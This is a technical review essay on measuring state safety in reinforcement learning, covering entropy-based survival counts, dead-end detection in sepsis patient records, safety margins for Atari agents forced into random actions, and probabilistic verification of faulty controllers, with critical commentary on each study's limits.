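Now take a policy that never fails during those T steps. It can produce only the N(s) surviving sequences, so its entropy over the whole sequence is at most ln N(s), which it reaches if all of them are equally likely. A policy can achieve this by choosing each action in proportion to the number of surviving sequences that begin with it. So

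largest entropy = ln N(s) = T ln n + ln P(survive T random actions from s).

The term T ln n is the same for every state, so ranking states by their safety under random action gives the same order as ranking them by the maximum entropy of a never-failing policy. The entropy of the sequence is the sum of the average entropies of the single choices, which the training bonus adds up. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2018) proves a result of this kind for the paths of a Markov chain.

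The table shows both scores for three steps in the walled corridor, where there are eight possible sequences. The last column is for the policy with the largest entropy.

| Cell | Viable actions | Surviving sequences | Survival under random action | Largest entropy | Chance that the first step is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | 1.10 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 of 2 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1.79 | 0.67 |
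| 3 | 2 of 2 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1.95 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 2 of 2 | 8 of 8 | 1 | 2.08 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2 of 2 | 8 of 8 | 1 | 2.08 | 0.5 |

The policy with the largest entropy moves away from the failure cell rather than acting at random, because more of the surviving sequences begin with a move in that direction.

If we count only the sequences that end in a viable state, N(s)/nᵀ becomes the chance of surviving T random actions followed by the safest policy. For one step, this is the share of viable actions. (Forcing a few random actions on a trained agent is an experimental version of the same idea.)

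The identity also connects entropy with the decay rate. In the row of three cells with failure at both ends, the probability of surviving under random actions is multiplied by 0.805 at each step. With three actions, the number of surviving sequences therefore grows by a factor of 3 × 0.805 = 2.41 per step. A policy that never leaves the row can then have an average entropy of at most ln 2.41 = 0.88 per step in the long run, compared with ln 3 = 1.10 if failure were impossible.

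Even in deterministic systems, the identity holds only if the entropy sum is undiscounted and every state has the same number of actions. Massiani and colleagues discount later entropy. If the number of actions varies, a state can yield more entropy just because more actions are available there. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of the bonus that removes this second problem by subtracting the logarithm of the number of available actions at each step.

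Their own experiments use the ordinary bonus and no reward. Death leaves an agent with no choices, so maximising future entropy requires staying alive. In one experiment, an agent in a grid of four rooms loses energy at every step and has to find food. An agent acting at random ran out of energy before it had seen much of the grid. The agent that maximised entropy built up a store of energy, visited all four rooms and went almost straight to the food when its energy was low.

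### Pendulums and hopping robots under disturbance

Massiani and colleagues first used a grid with a cliff along part of the bottom row and a target column on the right. The agent lost one point per step until it reached the target. As the temperature rose, its most likely path moved further from the cliff and took longer.

In this version a fence made the cliff impossible to enter. A learning agent usually has no such fence, so Massiani and colleagues replaced it with a penalty for failure. An agent trained this way always gives fatal actions a small probability. They prove that a large enough penalty makes this probability as small as the user likes, and that the agent is then completely safe if it always takes its policy's most likely action. The penalty has to grow with the temperature, because a large entropy bonus can outweigh a fixed penalty.

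The other tests used two standard simulated robots. A pendulum started upright and earned more reward the closer it leaned to 40 degrees, an angle its motor was too weak to hold. It failed if it fell past 90 degrees. A one-legged hopper earned reward for moving forward without falling. Both trained without disturbances. In the tests, each robot took its most likely action at every step, plus a random error of up to the amount shown in the table. The table gives the share of episodes without a failure, averaged over 25 training runs of 100 episodes each.

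| Temperature | Pendulum, error up to 1 | Pendulum, error up to 2 | Hopper, no error | Hopper, error up to 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The pendulum's commands range from −2 to 2, so an error of 2 can cancel the strongest command. At higher temperatures the pendulum stayed closer to upright, which reduced its reward but gave it a larger margin for error. The hopper learned a slower gait, and in some runs it stood still. Its results varied widely between runs and were slightly worse at a temperature of 1.0 than at 0.9.

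The experiments compare different temperatures but no other ways of making a policy robust, such as adding errors during training, and they don't measure random-policy hazard directly. They are good evidence that an entropy bonus combined with a penalty for failure can make an agent safer under disturbance, but only indirect evidence that a count of surviving sequences predicts how much safer the agent will be.

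Other work suggests that the benefit has limits. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows that the bonus can make training fail on tasks that require precise control. In *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), more entropy made policies less sensitive to noisy observations in two chaotic systems, but in one of them the effect reversed beyond a certain point. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) proves that the bonus protects an agent's return against certain changes in its environment, but a robust return doesn't guarantee a low hazard.

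The counting argument explains why a competent agent might care about random-policy hazard. An agent with perfect control can safely walk along the edge of a cliff, and only the minimal hazard matters to it. But if a gust of wind or a faulty motor may change its actions, it is safer in a state where most actions, and most sequences of actions, lead to survival.

How far ahead to count safe actions depends on how long the disturbances last. Suppose state A has four actions, one of which is fatal, while the other three lead to permanent safety. State B has no fatal actions, but every action leads to a ledge where half the actions are fatal at every step. After one random action followed by the safest policy, the chance of survival is 0.75 from A and 1 from B. After four random actions, it is still 0.75 from A but 0.125 from B.

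### When outcomes are random

The identity does not hold when the same action can have different results. Survival under random action depends on the ordinary average over those results, while entropy depends on the average of the logarithms, which corresponds to a geometric mean. The equation Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues use to compute their agent's values adds over actions but takes this geometric mean over random outcomes.

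The two averages can rank actions differently. Suppose 16 sequences of further actions are possible after each action. A risky action leads with equal probability to a state where all 16 sequences avoid failure or to one where only 1 does. A steady action always leads to a state where 6 do. Under random action, the chance of survival is 0.53 after the risky action and 0.375 after the steady one. But the geometric mean of 16 and 1 is 4, which is less than 6, so a policy that maximises entropy favours the steady action.

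The difference is largest when every action carries some risk. If each of four actions fails with probability 0.01, a random agent survives one step with probability 0.99, but there is no never-failing policy whose entropy we could measure. More generally, a geometric mean is never larger than an ordinary average, so an entropy-based estimate of survival can be too low in a noisy system but not too high.

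The identity would hold again only if the agent could choose random outcomes as well as its actions. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) describes this as a known fault of the maximum-entropy framework. A naive version in effect lets the agent influence random outcomes, so it takes risks as if the bad results would not happen. Holding the dynamics fixed and optimising only the actions fixes this, but loses the exact link with survival. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021) similarly corrects a method that infers safety constraints from examples and had worked only in deterministic systems.

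Treating random outcomes as additional options doesn't help either. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave an agent a bonus for unpredictable results, and a larger bonus attracted it more strongly to a room where its actions had no predictable effect.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) defines a state as viable if some policy can survive from it for a set number of steps with at least a chosen probability. The definition uses a probability because unbounded noise could otherwise leave a system with no viable states.

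They use this definition to train a filter that replaces an unsafe action with the nearest one it allows, and training discourages the filter from blocking more actions than necessary. They train the filter entirely inside a learned model of the robot, and it avoids situations where the model's predictions are uncertain. On a simulated walker with 17 state variables and 6 actions, and on a cart balancing a pole, the method had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the three comparison algorithms.

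This goes well beyond the one state variable and one action in Heim and colleagues' experiments, but the filter doesn't count viable actions. It also needs initial data from the robot, and Eisele and colleagues report that the method did not efficiently extend the region of reliable predictions on the walker.

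## Intensive care and the states that no treatment can rescue

Heim and colleagues' robots learned which actions leave survival possible. In some states survival is impossible whatever the action, and doctors would like to know when a patient is getting close to such a state. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, looked for these states in the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They tried to identify treatments to avoid, which they argue takes less data than finding the best treatment.

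They define a dead-end as a state from which a bad outcome is certain, whatever treatments follow. A patient can never leave a dead-end, but the bad outcome may come many steps later, and there may be no sign that the patient has entered one. A rescue state is one from which the right treatments make recovery certain, though the patient can still die if the doctors choose badly. The minimal hazard is 1 in a dead-end and 0 in a rescue state.

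### A bridge four cells long

A state can have a high random-policy hazard even when failure is easy to avoid from it. Suppose a narrow bridge of four cells joins two banks. In each cell, a walker steps forwards, backwards, left or right with equal probability. A step left or right takes the walker over the edge, and the walker then falls for a random number of steps before hitting the ground, which is the failure state. The episode also ends if the walker reaches either bank.

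The chance of crossing from cell x satisfies c(x) = ¼c(x−1) + ¼c(x+1), with c = 0 on the near bank and c = 1 on the far bank. The solutions for the four cells are 1/209, 4/209, 15/209 and 56/209. By symmetry, the chances of returning to the near bank are the same numbers in reverse order. In all other cases the walker falls.

| Position | Falls | Returns | Crosses | Minimal hazard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
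| Cell 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Cell 2 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Cell 3 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Cell 4 | 0.73 | 0.005 | 0.27 | 0 |
| In the air | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A walker who only steps forwards never falls, so every cell of the bridge is a rescue state, while every position in the air is a dead-end. The random-policy hazard is 0.91 in the middle cells and 1 in the air. The gap is smaller on longer bridges, and in the middle of a nine-cell bridge the hazard is 0.997, so no fixed threshold below 1 would separate the middle of every bridge from the air.

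Measuring hazard under a trained agent's policy can mislead in the same way. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-ends Avoidance and Recovery* that judging states by the policy that pursues the task makes agents too cautious. They instead judge states by a policy trained only to avoid harm.

Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, studied environments like the bridge because agents learn so slowly in them. They call the combination of many dead-ends and distant rewards the "bridge effect". *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning*, a related patent application (Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri, 2020), says the effect occurs when a random policy has a lower chance of reaching a reward in N steps than of entering a dead-end, for every N above 1. The four-cell bridge meets this definition,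 since a random walker in cell 1 falls with probability 0.5 on the first step and almost never crosses. Here the random policy shows how hard the bridge is to explore, not how dangerous it is to an agent that already knows how to cross.

### Limiting an action by its danger

The 2019 and 2021 papers use the same rule for avoiding dead-ends. If a treatment leads to death or a dead-end at the next step with probability at least λ, doctors should choose it with probability at most 1 − λ. For example, if a treatment does so 80% of the time, they should choose it at most 20% of the time.

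Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, so Fatemi and colleagues replace them with a quantity that an agent can learn. They give a reward of −1 for reaching death and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. Geibel and Wysotzki use the same construction, but they assume a given policy after the first step, whereas Fatemi and colleagues assume the best possible treatment. If the resulting value is Q_D(s,a), then −Q_D(s,a) is the total probability that treatment a kills the patient directly, leads to a dead-end, or does neither but is followed by a death that even the best treatment fails to prevent. This is the lowest hazard that any policy can achieve after treatment a. A policy always satisfies the rule if it chooses each treatment with probability at most 1 + Q_D(s,a). This limit is slightly stricter than necessary because Q_D also counts the later deaths that follow neither a direct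 death nor a dead-end.

With discounting, a long dead-end would look much safer than a short one.

Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri use the limits to build a "secured random walk". It starts by choosing all actions with equal probability and, as it learns, chooses each in proportion to 1 + Q_D. On the four-cell bridge it eventually steps only forwards or backwards, with equal probability, so it never falls and crosses from cell 1 with probability 0.2 instead of 0.005. On a bridge of 15 cells the chance would be 1 in 16, instead of about 1 in 400 million for the ordinary random walker.

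Their own experiments are consistent with this. On bridges of length 11 to 15, they say, ordinary Q-learning may need millions of episodes, whereas the secured agent learned to cross a bridge of length 25 in fewer than 3,000. But the agent has to fall before it learns that stepping sideways is fatal, which is acceptable in a game but not in intensive care.

The rule limits each action separately, so it doesn't limit the total danger. Suppose one treatment is harmless and five others each lead to a dead-end 80% of the time. A policy that picks each of the five with probability 0.2 and never picks the harmless one satisfies the rule, yet the patient still reaches a dead-end 80% of the time.

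The limits can also add up to less than 1, and then no policy can obey them. If there are only two actions and each leads to a dead-end with probability 0.8, each has a limit of 0.2, but their probabilities must add up to 1. The secured random walk chooses each with probability 0.5. The patent application claims that the walk always satisfies the rule, which can't be true in such a state. With 25 treatments, as in the hospital study, this happens only when almost all of them are nearly certain to end in death, but the choice of treatment may matter most for those patients.

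### Between rescue and dead-end

Most patients are in neither a rescue state nor a dead-end. A graded definition covers them by calling a state p-irrecoverable if its minimal hazard is at least p, which makes a dead-end the case p = 1. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, instead measure the chance of success. They compute the highest probability of reaching a goal from each state, call the state a dead-end if that probability is 0, and interpret one minus that probability as the smallest chance of running into a dead-end.

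The definition must compare policies, not fixed sequences of actions. Thomas and colleagues could define irrecoverable states by sequences because their dynamics are deterministic. But suppose a patient has one of two infections with equal probability, each responds to a different drug, and a test shows which infection it is. Any sequence of treatments fixed before the test has a hazard of at least 0.5, but a doctor who reads the result never fails, so the minimal hazard is 0.

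Using a penalty instead of a probability can put such states in the wrong order. In an example by Kolobov and colleagues, entering a dead-end costs D. Another state has only one action, which costs ε(D+1) and reaches the goal with probability ε and a dead-end otherwise. Its expected cost is D + ε, so it scores worse than a dead-end, however large D is. They fix this by letting the agent give up at a cost of D whenever continuing would cost at least as much. Both states then cost D, which may be reasonable for a missed concert, one of their examples, but a doctor would want to know that a chance remained.

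Fatemi and colleagues tested their method on a small grid called LifeGate, which has states of all these kinds. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, and it must reach a "life gate" without entering a "death gate". In ordinary cells, a drift pushes it right 40% of the time, whatever action it chooses. In dead-end cells, its actions have no effect, and it moves right with probability 0.7 and otherwise stays put until it reaches a death gate. If the gate is seven cells away, this takes ten steps on average. The agent observes only its position, so nothing it observes marks a cell as a dead end.

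An ordinary cell immediately to the left of a dead-end cell is the last place where a warning could help, and its minimal hazard is at least 0.4 because the agent can't prevent the push.

The agent learned Q_D and a second value, Q_R, which estimates the highest chance of success using a reward of 1 for reaching a life gate. Training stopped before the values had fully settled, but thresholds of −0.7 for Q_D and 0.7 for Q_R still separated most dead-ends from the other cells, with a few errors, including some along the top row of the dead-end region. A Q_D threshold of −0.2 gave an earlier warning.

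If every episode ends in success or failure, Q_R equals 1 + Q_D, so the second value adds no information in principle. It is still useful because the agent estimates the two separately, and the estimates are unlikely to have all the same errors.

### The records of 19,611 patients

The hospital data come from MIMIC-III, a public database of patients at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Fatemi and colleagues selected 19,611 adults with sepsis, of whom 1,881 (9.6%) died. They divided each stay into four-hour steps and described each step with 44 measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure. At each step the doctors' decision was one of 25 combinations of five dose levels of intravenous fluid and five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

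A single set of measurements leaves out too much of a patient's history to serve as a state. A neural network trained to predict the next measurements therefore compressed each patient's measurements and treatments so far into 64 numbers. Two more networks estimated Q_D and Q_R from those numbers. Training used 75% of the patients, validation 5% and testing 20%.

A patient got a red flag if Q_D was at or below −0.25 and Q_R at or below 0.75, and a yellow flag for the looser thresholds of −0.15 and 0.85. The table gives the share of test patients with each flag at a given time before the end of their record.

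| Hours before the end | Red, died | Red, survived | Yellow, died | Yellow, survived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 72 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.2% | 9.7% | 1.5% |
| 24 | 10.6% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 1.4% |
| 12 | 14.7% | 0.2% | 17.1% | 1.7% |
| 8 | 17.8% | 0.2% | 15.6% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 0.3% | 17.6% | 1.5% |

Red flags were rare among survivors and became steadily more common among patients who died. Survivors outnumbered those who died by more than nine to one, so even a small percentage of survivors can be many patients. If all the test patients had stayed at least 24 hours, about 30 who died and 3 who survived would have had a red flag at that point. About 38 who died and 37 who survived would have had a yellow flag.

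Even four hours before death, 60% of the patients who died had no flag of either colour. In their first eight hours, 89% of those who died had no flag, which suggests that few of them were already beyond help on arrival. Long-lasting flags were more informative. About a third of the patients who died had a red flag that lasted more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

These error rates are probably somewhat optimistic. Fatemi and colleagues say they chose the thresholds from histograms of the estimated values, and those histograms plot the values for the test patients.

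### What a red flag means

A threshold of −0.25 is far from the −1 that defines a dead-end. Taken literally, it marks a patient whose chance of dying is at least 25% even with the best later treatment. But the learned values aren't reliable probabilities, so the thresholds are best understood as cut-offs on a score. To compensate for the small number of deaths, each training batch of 64 steps included two extra final steps from patients who died, which makes death look more likely than it was. Q-learning tends to overestimate values, which has the opposite effect.

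The score for a state was also the median of the values for the 25 treatments, whereas the minimal hazard depends on the best one. The median protects against a treatment whose value the network has badly overestimated. But a state gets a red flag once 13 of the 25 treatments look dangerous, even if the other 12 are safe.

On the four-cell bridge, this rule would raise a red flag everywhere. The two sideways steps have a Q_D of −1 and the other two have 0, so the median is −0.5. If either bank counts as a success, the median of Q_R is 0.5, which is also past its threshold. The rule would treat a walker who can easily reach safety as beyond rescue. Like Heim and colleagues' measure, the median partly reflects how many of the available actions are safe, so it depends on how finely the designer divides the doses.

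The paper's estimates show that flagged patients often still had treatment options. In 151 patients with enough data before and after their first flag, the fifth-best treatment had a clearly better value than the one the doctors gave. Fatemi and colleagues warn that even a red flag is not a mathematical dead-end, and that nobody should use it alone to withhold treatment.

Such use could make the flag appear more accurate than it is. In the records, patients count as having died if their last entry comes shortly before death, even if they or their family asked to stop treatment. In one example that the paper presents as confirming a dead-end, nurses' notes describe relatives discussing whether to withdraw life support. A death after treatment is stopped doesn't prove that no treatment could have worked.

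### Treatments missing from the records

Calling a state a dead-end is a claim about every possible treatment, but records contain only the treatments that doctors chose. If no patient in a certain condition received a low dose of fluid, the data can't show what it would have done. In a simple table of values, an untried treatment keeps the value the designer gave it at the start, so it looks fatal if that value was −1 and perfectly safe if it was 0. The secured random walk starts from 0 because the agent will soon try the action and correct the mistake, which is impossible with old records. A neural network instead estimates the value from similar patients, and that estimate may be no better.

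The 25 treatments vary only the doses of fluids and vasopressors, so "no treatment can help" here means that no dose of these two would help.

Fatemi and colleagues argue, with good reason, that avoiding dead-ends is still easier than finding the best treatment. Every state that follows a dead-end is either another dead-end or death, so an agent can learn the values of dead-ends without knowing anything about the rest of the system. To find the best treatment, it would have to compare everything that might follow from each choice. Learning to avoid dead-ends therefore requires less data, but the agent still has no help with a treatment that is absent from the data.

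The second problem is that doctors give stronger treatment to sicker patients. Suppose half of the patients with identical measurements are severely ill, but their records don't show it. Half of the severe cases and a tenth of the others die, whichever drug they get. Doctors can tell them apart at the bedside, and give a strong drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the others. In the records, 42% of patients on the strong drug die, compared with 18% of the rest. The drug looks more than twice as dangerous although it has no effect, and the rule would limit its use to 58%. Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, list lifestyle and insurance status among the things that influence treatment decisions in this way.

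This affects one of the main findings of the 2021 study. In the 151 patients, the estimated values fell sharply 4 to 8 hours before the first flag, just as doses of fluids and vasopressors rose. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the treatment may have helped push patients into dead-ends. The same pattern would appear if doctors raised the doses because patients were deteriorating. The researchers reply that survivors and non-survivors had similar values and severity scores before the flag, so the groups weren't inherently different. But they selected both groups by when the patients' values crossed the same threshold, which by itself makes the earlier values similar, and the groups may still have differed in ways that nobody recorded.

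The same caution applies to the claim that 12% of treatments given to dying patients reduced their chances of survival. This is the share of treatments with a red flag 24 hours before death. In a true dead-end every treatment, even a harmless one, has the worst possible value, so a flag on a treatment may only reflect the patient's state. At that time, 10.6% of the patients who died also had a red flag on their state.

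Random treatment would solve both problems, because doctors would try every treatment in every condition and their choices would not depend on how sick the patient was. Random action is useful in a simulator for the same reason. In a hospital, only a controlled trial of treatments that doctors already consider reasonable could come close to random treatment.

### A later test on patient records

Fatemi and colleagues had not tested their method on data from another hospital or asked clinicians to review its advice. In 2023, Killian and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original study, tested a revised version, again on past records. They report that it gave warnings 10 hours earlier on average and increased detection by 20%. Because the test used past records, it can't show whether a doctor who saw the warnings could have saved more patients.

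The revised method estimates the whole distribution of outcomes for each treatment and scores the treatment by the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. A penalty during training also lowers the values of treatments missing from the data. The average of the worst outcomes is never higher than the average of all outcomes, so at the same threshold warnings come at least as early as with the original method. This also applies to patients who survive, so the two methods can be compared fairly only at the same false-alarm rate.

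There is another reason to doubt that the worst-case average itself explains the improvement. The outcome for Q_D is either −1 or 0, so if the estimates were exact, the average of the worst 10% of outcomes would be −10 times the hazard, with a minimum of −1. A patient with a 5% hazard would score −0.5, and every patient with a hazard of 10% or more would score −1, the same as one in a dead-end. Patients with hazards below 10% would be in the same order as before, and Fatemi and colleagues could have flagged the same ones with a looser threshold. Any real advantage would have to come from how the new networks handle errors and gaps in the data.

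## Atari agents forced to act at random for a few steps

In *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Grushin, Woods and colleagues interrupt a trained agent in a video game, make it take several random actions and then return control to it, with whatever skills and faults it has. They want to help people who oversee drones or self-driving trucks decide when to pay attention. Heim and colleagues' measure differs in that it followed a single random action with the safest possible policy. A longer paper by Grushin, Woods and colleagues, *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives their full method.

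### Criticality and the safety margin

The true criticality of a moment is the expected drop in return if the agent's next n actions are random:

c(n) = (expected return if the agent acts normally) − (expected return if its next n actions are random).

Every available action is equally likely, including the one the agent would have chosen. The safety margin is the largest n for which c(1) through c(n) all stay within a tolerance that the user sets. If a single random action is enough to exceed the tolerance, the margin is 0.

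If the only reward is Geibel and Wysotzki's undiscounted penalty of 1 for failure, true criticality is the hazard when the agent takes n random actions and then follows its policy, minus the learned-policy hazard. In the corridor with a safe exit, an agent that always steps right has a learned-policy hazard of 0, so its criticality is the random-policy hazard over a horizon of n steps. With a tolerance of 0.2, its margins in cells 1 to 3 are 0, 1 and 4 random actions. In cell 4 the margin is unlimited, because an agent that always acts at random from there fails only 20% of the time.

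Grushin and colleagues considered replacing the agent's action with the one it rates worst, as researchers who attack agents do. They decided against it because an agent may be wrong about which action is worst, and the measure is supposed to reveal such mistakes. They also rejected the variance of the return as a measure. Suppose one of 21 actions earns 100 and the other 20 earn −100. An agent that knows the right action loses about 190 on average by choosing at random. If the actions instead earn −100, −90 and so on up to 100, it loses only 100 on average, but the variance is twice as high.

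True criticality takes too long to compute while an agent is running because it requires playing out the future many times. The method therefore also needs a proxy criticality, a number that is quick to compute and tends to rise with true criticality. The proxy here is the gap between the agent's highest-rated and lowest-rated actions, a measure adapted from work by Lin and colleagues (2017) on attacking game-playing agents. Of the two training algorithms, APE-X learns an estimated return for each action, so the gap is the difference between two estimated returns. A3C learns a probability for each action, and the gap is the difference between the logarithms of two probabilities.

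### Saving the game and playing it again

The measurement works like this:

1. The agent plays a whole episode. The program records the proxy at every step, picks one moment and saves the state of the game there.
2. From the saved state, the agent continues normally, and the program adds up its discounted reward over the next 459 steps.
3. The program reloads the state, replaces the next n actions with random ones, returns control to the agent and adds up the reward over the same 459 steps. It does this at least ten times, and stops when the average is accurate to within 0.2 with 95% confidence.
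4. The difference between the normal reward and the average from step 3 is the estimated true criticality.

The discount factor is 0.99, so rewards more than 459 steps away have less than 1% of their undiscounted weight. Grushin and colleagues repeated the procedure for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions in 1,000 episodes per agent. They chose the moment at random in half the episodes. Most moments have a low proxy, so in the other half they chose moments that gave a wider spread of proxy values. Two games with two agents each took about a week on one desktop computer.

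Grushin and colleagues ran the normal continuation only once because both games are deterministic, but they note that APE-X adds some noise to its estimates even after training. A second normal run could therefore have earned a different reward, and the stated accuracy of 0.2 doesn't account for this source of error.

### From a table of losses to a margin

The 1,000 measurements show how true criticality varies among moments with similar proxy values. For each proxy value and each n, Grushin and colleagues find a loss that about 95% of such moments stay below, and they ensure that this bound never falls as the proxy rises. They put the bounds in a lookup table that a running agent can consult immediately.

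Here is a made-up version for three proxy values:

| Proxy | 1 random action | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Medium | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 2.0 |
| High | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.9 |

With a tolerance of 1, the margins at the low, medium and high proxies are 8, 2 and 2. The medium margin is only 2 because the loss from four random actions exceeds the tolerance, even though the loss from eight is 0.95. With a tolerance of 0.5, the margins are 4, 2 and 0. At this tolerance, the true margin at the low proxy might be 5, 6 or 7, but the table has no entries for those numbers of actions.

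The dip in the medium row is based on a result from Pong. For the APE-X agent, the bound on the loss was usually lower for 32 random actions than for 16. Random actions could leave this agent "confused", so that it lost a second point after regaining control, and in some cases this was more likely after 16 random actions than after 32.

The 95% is a share of moments, and the loss at each moment is an average over many random sequences. Suppose an agent normally earns 6 points, but after four random actions it earns 6 in nine runs out of ten and 1 in the tenth. The average loss is 0.5, which is within a tolerance of 0.5, but the chance of losing 5 points is 10%. The 2023 paper at one point describes the margin as the number of random actions with only a small chance of impairing performance beyond the tolerance, which is a stronger claim than the calculation supports.

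Grushin and colleagues built the bounds from 760 measurements and tested them on 200 others. Between 93% and 100% of the new losses were within the bound, depending on the game, the agent and n. These percentages combine all proxy values, so they don't show whether the bounds are equally reliable at the moments with the highest proxies, which matter most to a supervisor.

### Margins before the ship is destroyed

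The Pong agents won by 20 or 21 points out of a possible 21, so they hardly ever lost a point. Grushin and colleagues tested the warnings only in Beamrider, a shooting game in which the agents reached an intermediate score of about 7,000 points. For the A3C agent in Beamrider, one random action rarely mattered unless the proxy was above 5, but 16 random actions usually did some damage even at a proxy of 1.

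The table gives the average margin shortly before the agent's ship was destroyed, over 100 episodes.

| Tolerance | Agent | 1 step before | 2 steps before | 4 steps before | Whole episode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | APE-X | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | A3C | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 3.09 |
| 1.0 | APE-X | 2.00 | 2.50 | 4.50 | 4.72 |
| 1.0 | A3C | 2.48 | 4.00 | 3.42 | 9.20 |

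The A3C agent's margins were already well below average four steps before the end. The APE-X agent's margins were about average at that point and fell only in the last two steps. With a tolerance of 0.5, the APE-X agent's average margin was only 0.97, so at least half of the steps in its episodes must have had a margin of 0 or 1, and a margin of 1 is not a sign that failure is near.

Grushin and colleagues also report that 47% of the A3C agent's losses were in the lowest 5% of safety margins, and suggest that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent almost half of the losses. They measured the proxy one step before the ship was destroyed, and it was among the highest 5% of all proxy values in 47% of cases for A3C and 22% for APE-X. Both figures would be about 5% if the proxy were unrelated to losing, so it is related.

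The claim about prevention has much weaker support. A step lasts only a fraction of a second, and the ship may already be in a dead-end one step before it is destroyed. Nobody took over from the agent in these experiments, and the paper lists a study with human supervisors as future work. The lookup table contains no measurements from the last 32 steps of any episode, so the final margins depend on the table still being accurate there.

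### A trained controller whose actions sometimes go wrong

In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2020) also study a trained agent whose actions go wrong at random, but they calculate the probability of failure directly. The faults take specific forms, such as an action failing to execute, or "sticking" and executing twice. Each fault has a fixed probability at every step, and the agent is otherwise in control.

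Hazard depends heavily on the type of fault. If an action fails to execute, the corridor agent that always steps right stays where it is, and if an action sticks, it moves two cells to the right. Neither fault can take it to cell 0, so its hazard under both is 0 in every cell. But a single random action in cell 1 has an even chance of ending in failure. A low safety margin there would therefore be a poor guide to the risk from a motor that occasionally cuts out.

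Bacci and Parker's method, MOSAIC, finds an upper bound on the hazard for whole regions of starting states. It divides the states into boxes, each a range of values for every variable. If the agent's neural network would choose different actions within a box, the program splits the box until each part has only one action. It then calculates a box that is certain to contain every state the action could lead to, both with and without a fault. If any part of this box overlaps the failure states, the program counts the whole box as a failure. Repeating this for a set number of steps gives a finite decision process, and its highest probability of failure is the bound.

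The bound is never too low, but it can be too high, because a box may touch the failure states even if the agent would never reach them. Splitting the worst starting boxes and recalculating makes the bound more precise.

The tests used two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, in which each action had a 0.2 probability of sticking. Over seven steps, an agent has 1.4 faults on average and a 21% chance of none. In both tasks, the upper bound was at or near 0 for large regions of starting states. Elsewhere, a high upper bound could mean either real danger or boxes that were too large, and the method has no lower bound to distinguish the two.

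This is a much stronger guarantee than a safety margin because it covers every starting state in a region and concerns failure itself instead of average reward. But the designer needs exact equations for the system and the faults. The pendulum has only two state variables and the cart only four, yet seven steps took about 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for the cart, and the pendulum model grew to about 225,000 abstract states. Grushin and colleagues need only a simulator that can save and reload its state, and they could look 459 steps ahead in a game.

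### Agents that fail without any random action

True criticality measures only the damage that random actions add, so it is low when the agent is about to fail anyway. In a dead-end, the hazard is 1 with or without random actions, so the difference is 0 and the margin is unlimited. A corridor agent that always steps left also has an unlimited margin in every cell, because it fails from all of them and random actions can only help it.

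Grushin and colleagues acknowledge that true criticality is low when the agent's own actions destroy its ship. They expect the proxy to be high anyway, because the agent has learned from similar situations in which the choice of action did matter. The falling margins in Beamrider are consistent with that. But in such cases the warning is useful only because the estimated margin is too short. The agent is going to lose regardless, so it could act at random for longer than the margin in the table without doing any worse.

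Most of an agent's failures can occur without any interference. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests a way to find the moments when interfering with an agent does the most harm. In a simulated sumo contest, the agent failed 65% of the time without interference, 68% with interference at random moments and 88% with interference at the selected moments. A measure based on the added damage would include only the increase of 3 or 23 percentage points and leave out the 65% failure rate without interference.

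*SafeExplorer* (2026) reports similar figures for a simulated running robot trained with noise added to its actions. Over ten runs, the robot fell 164 times on average with no added noise, 182 times with a noise level of 0.05 and 388 times with 0.10. The difference between the first two averages is much smaller than the variation between runs. Some of the falls without added noise may still be due to random exploration during training.

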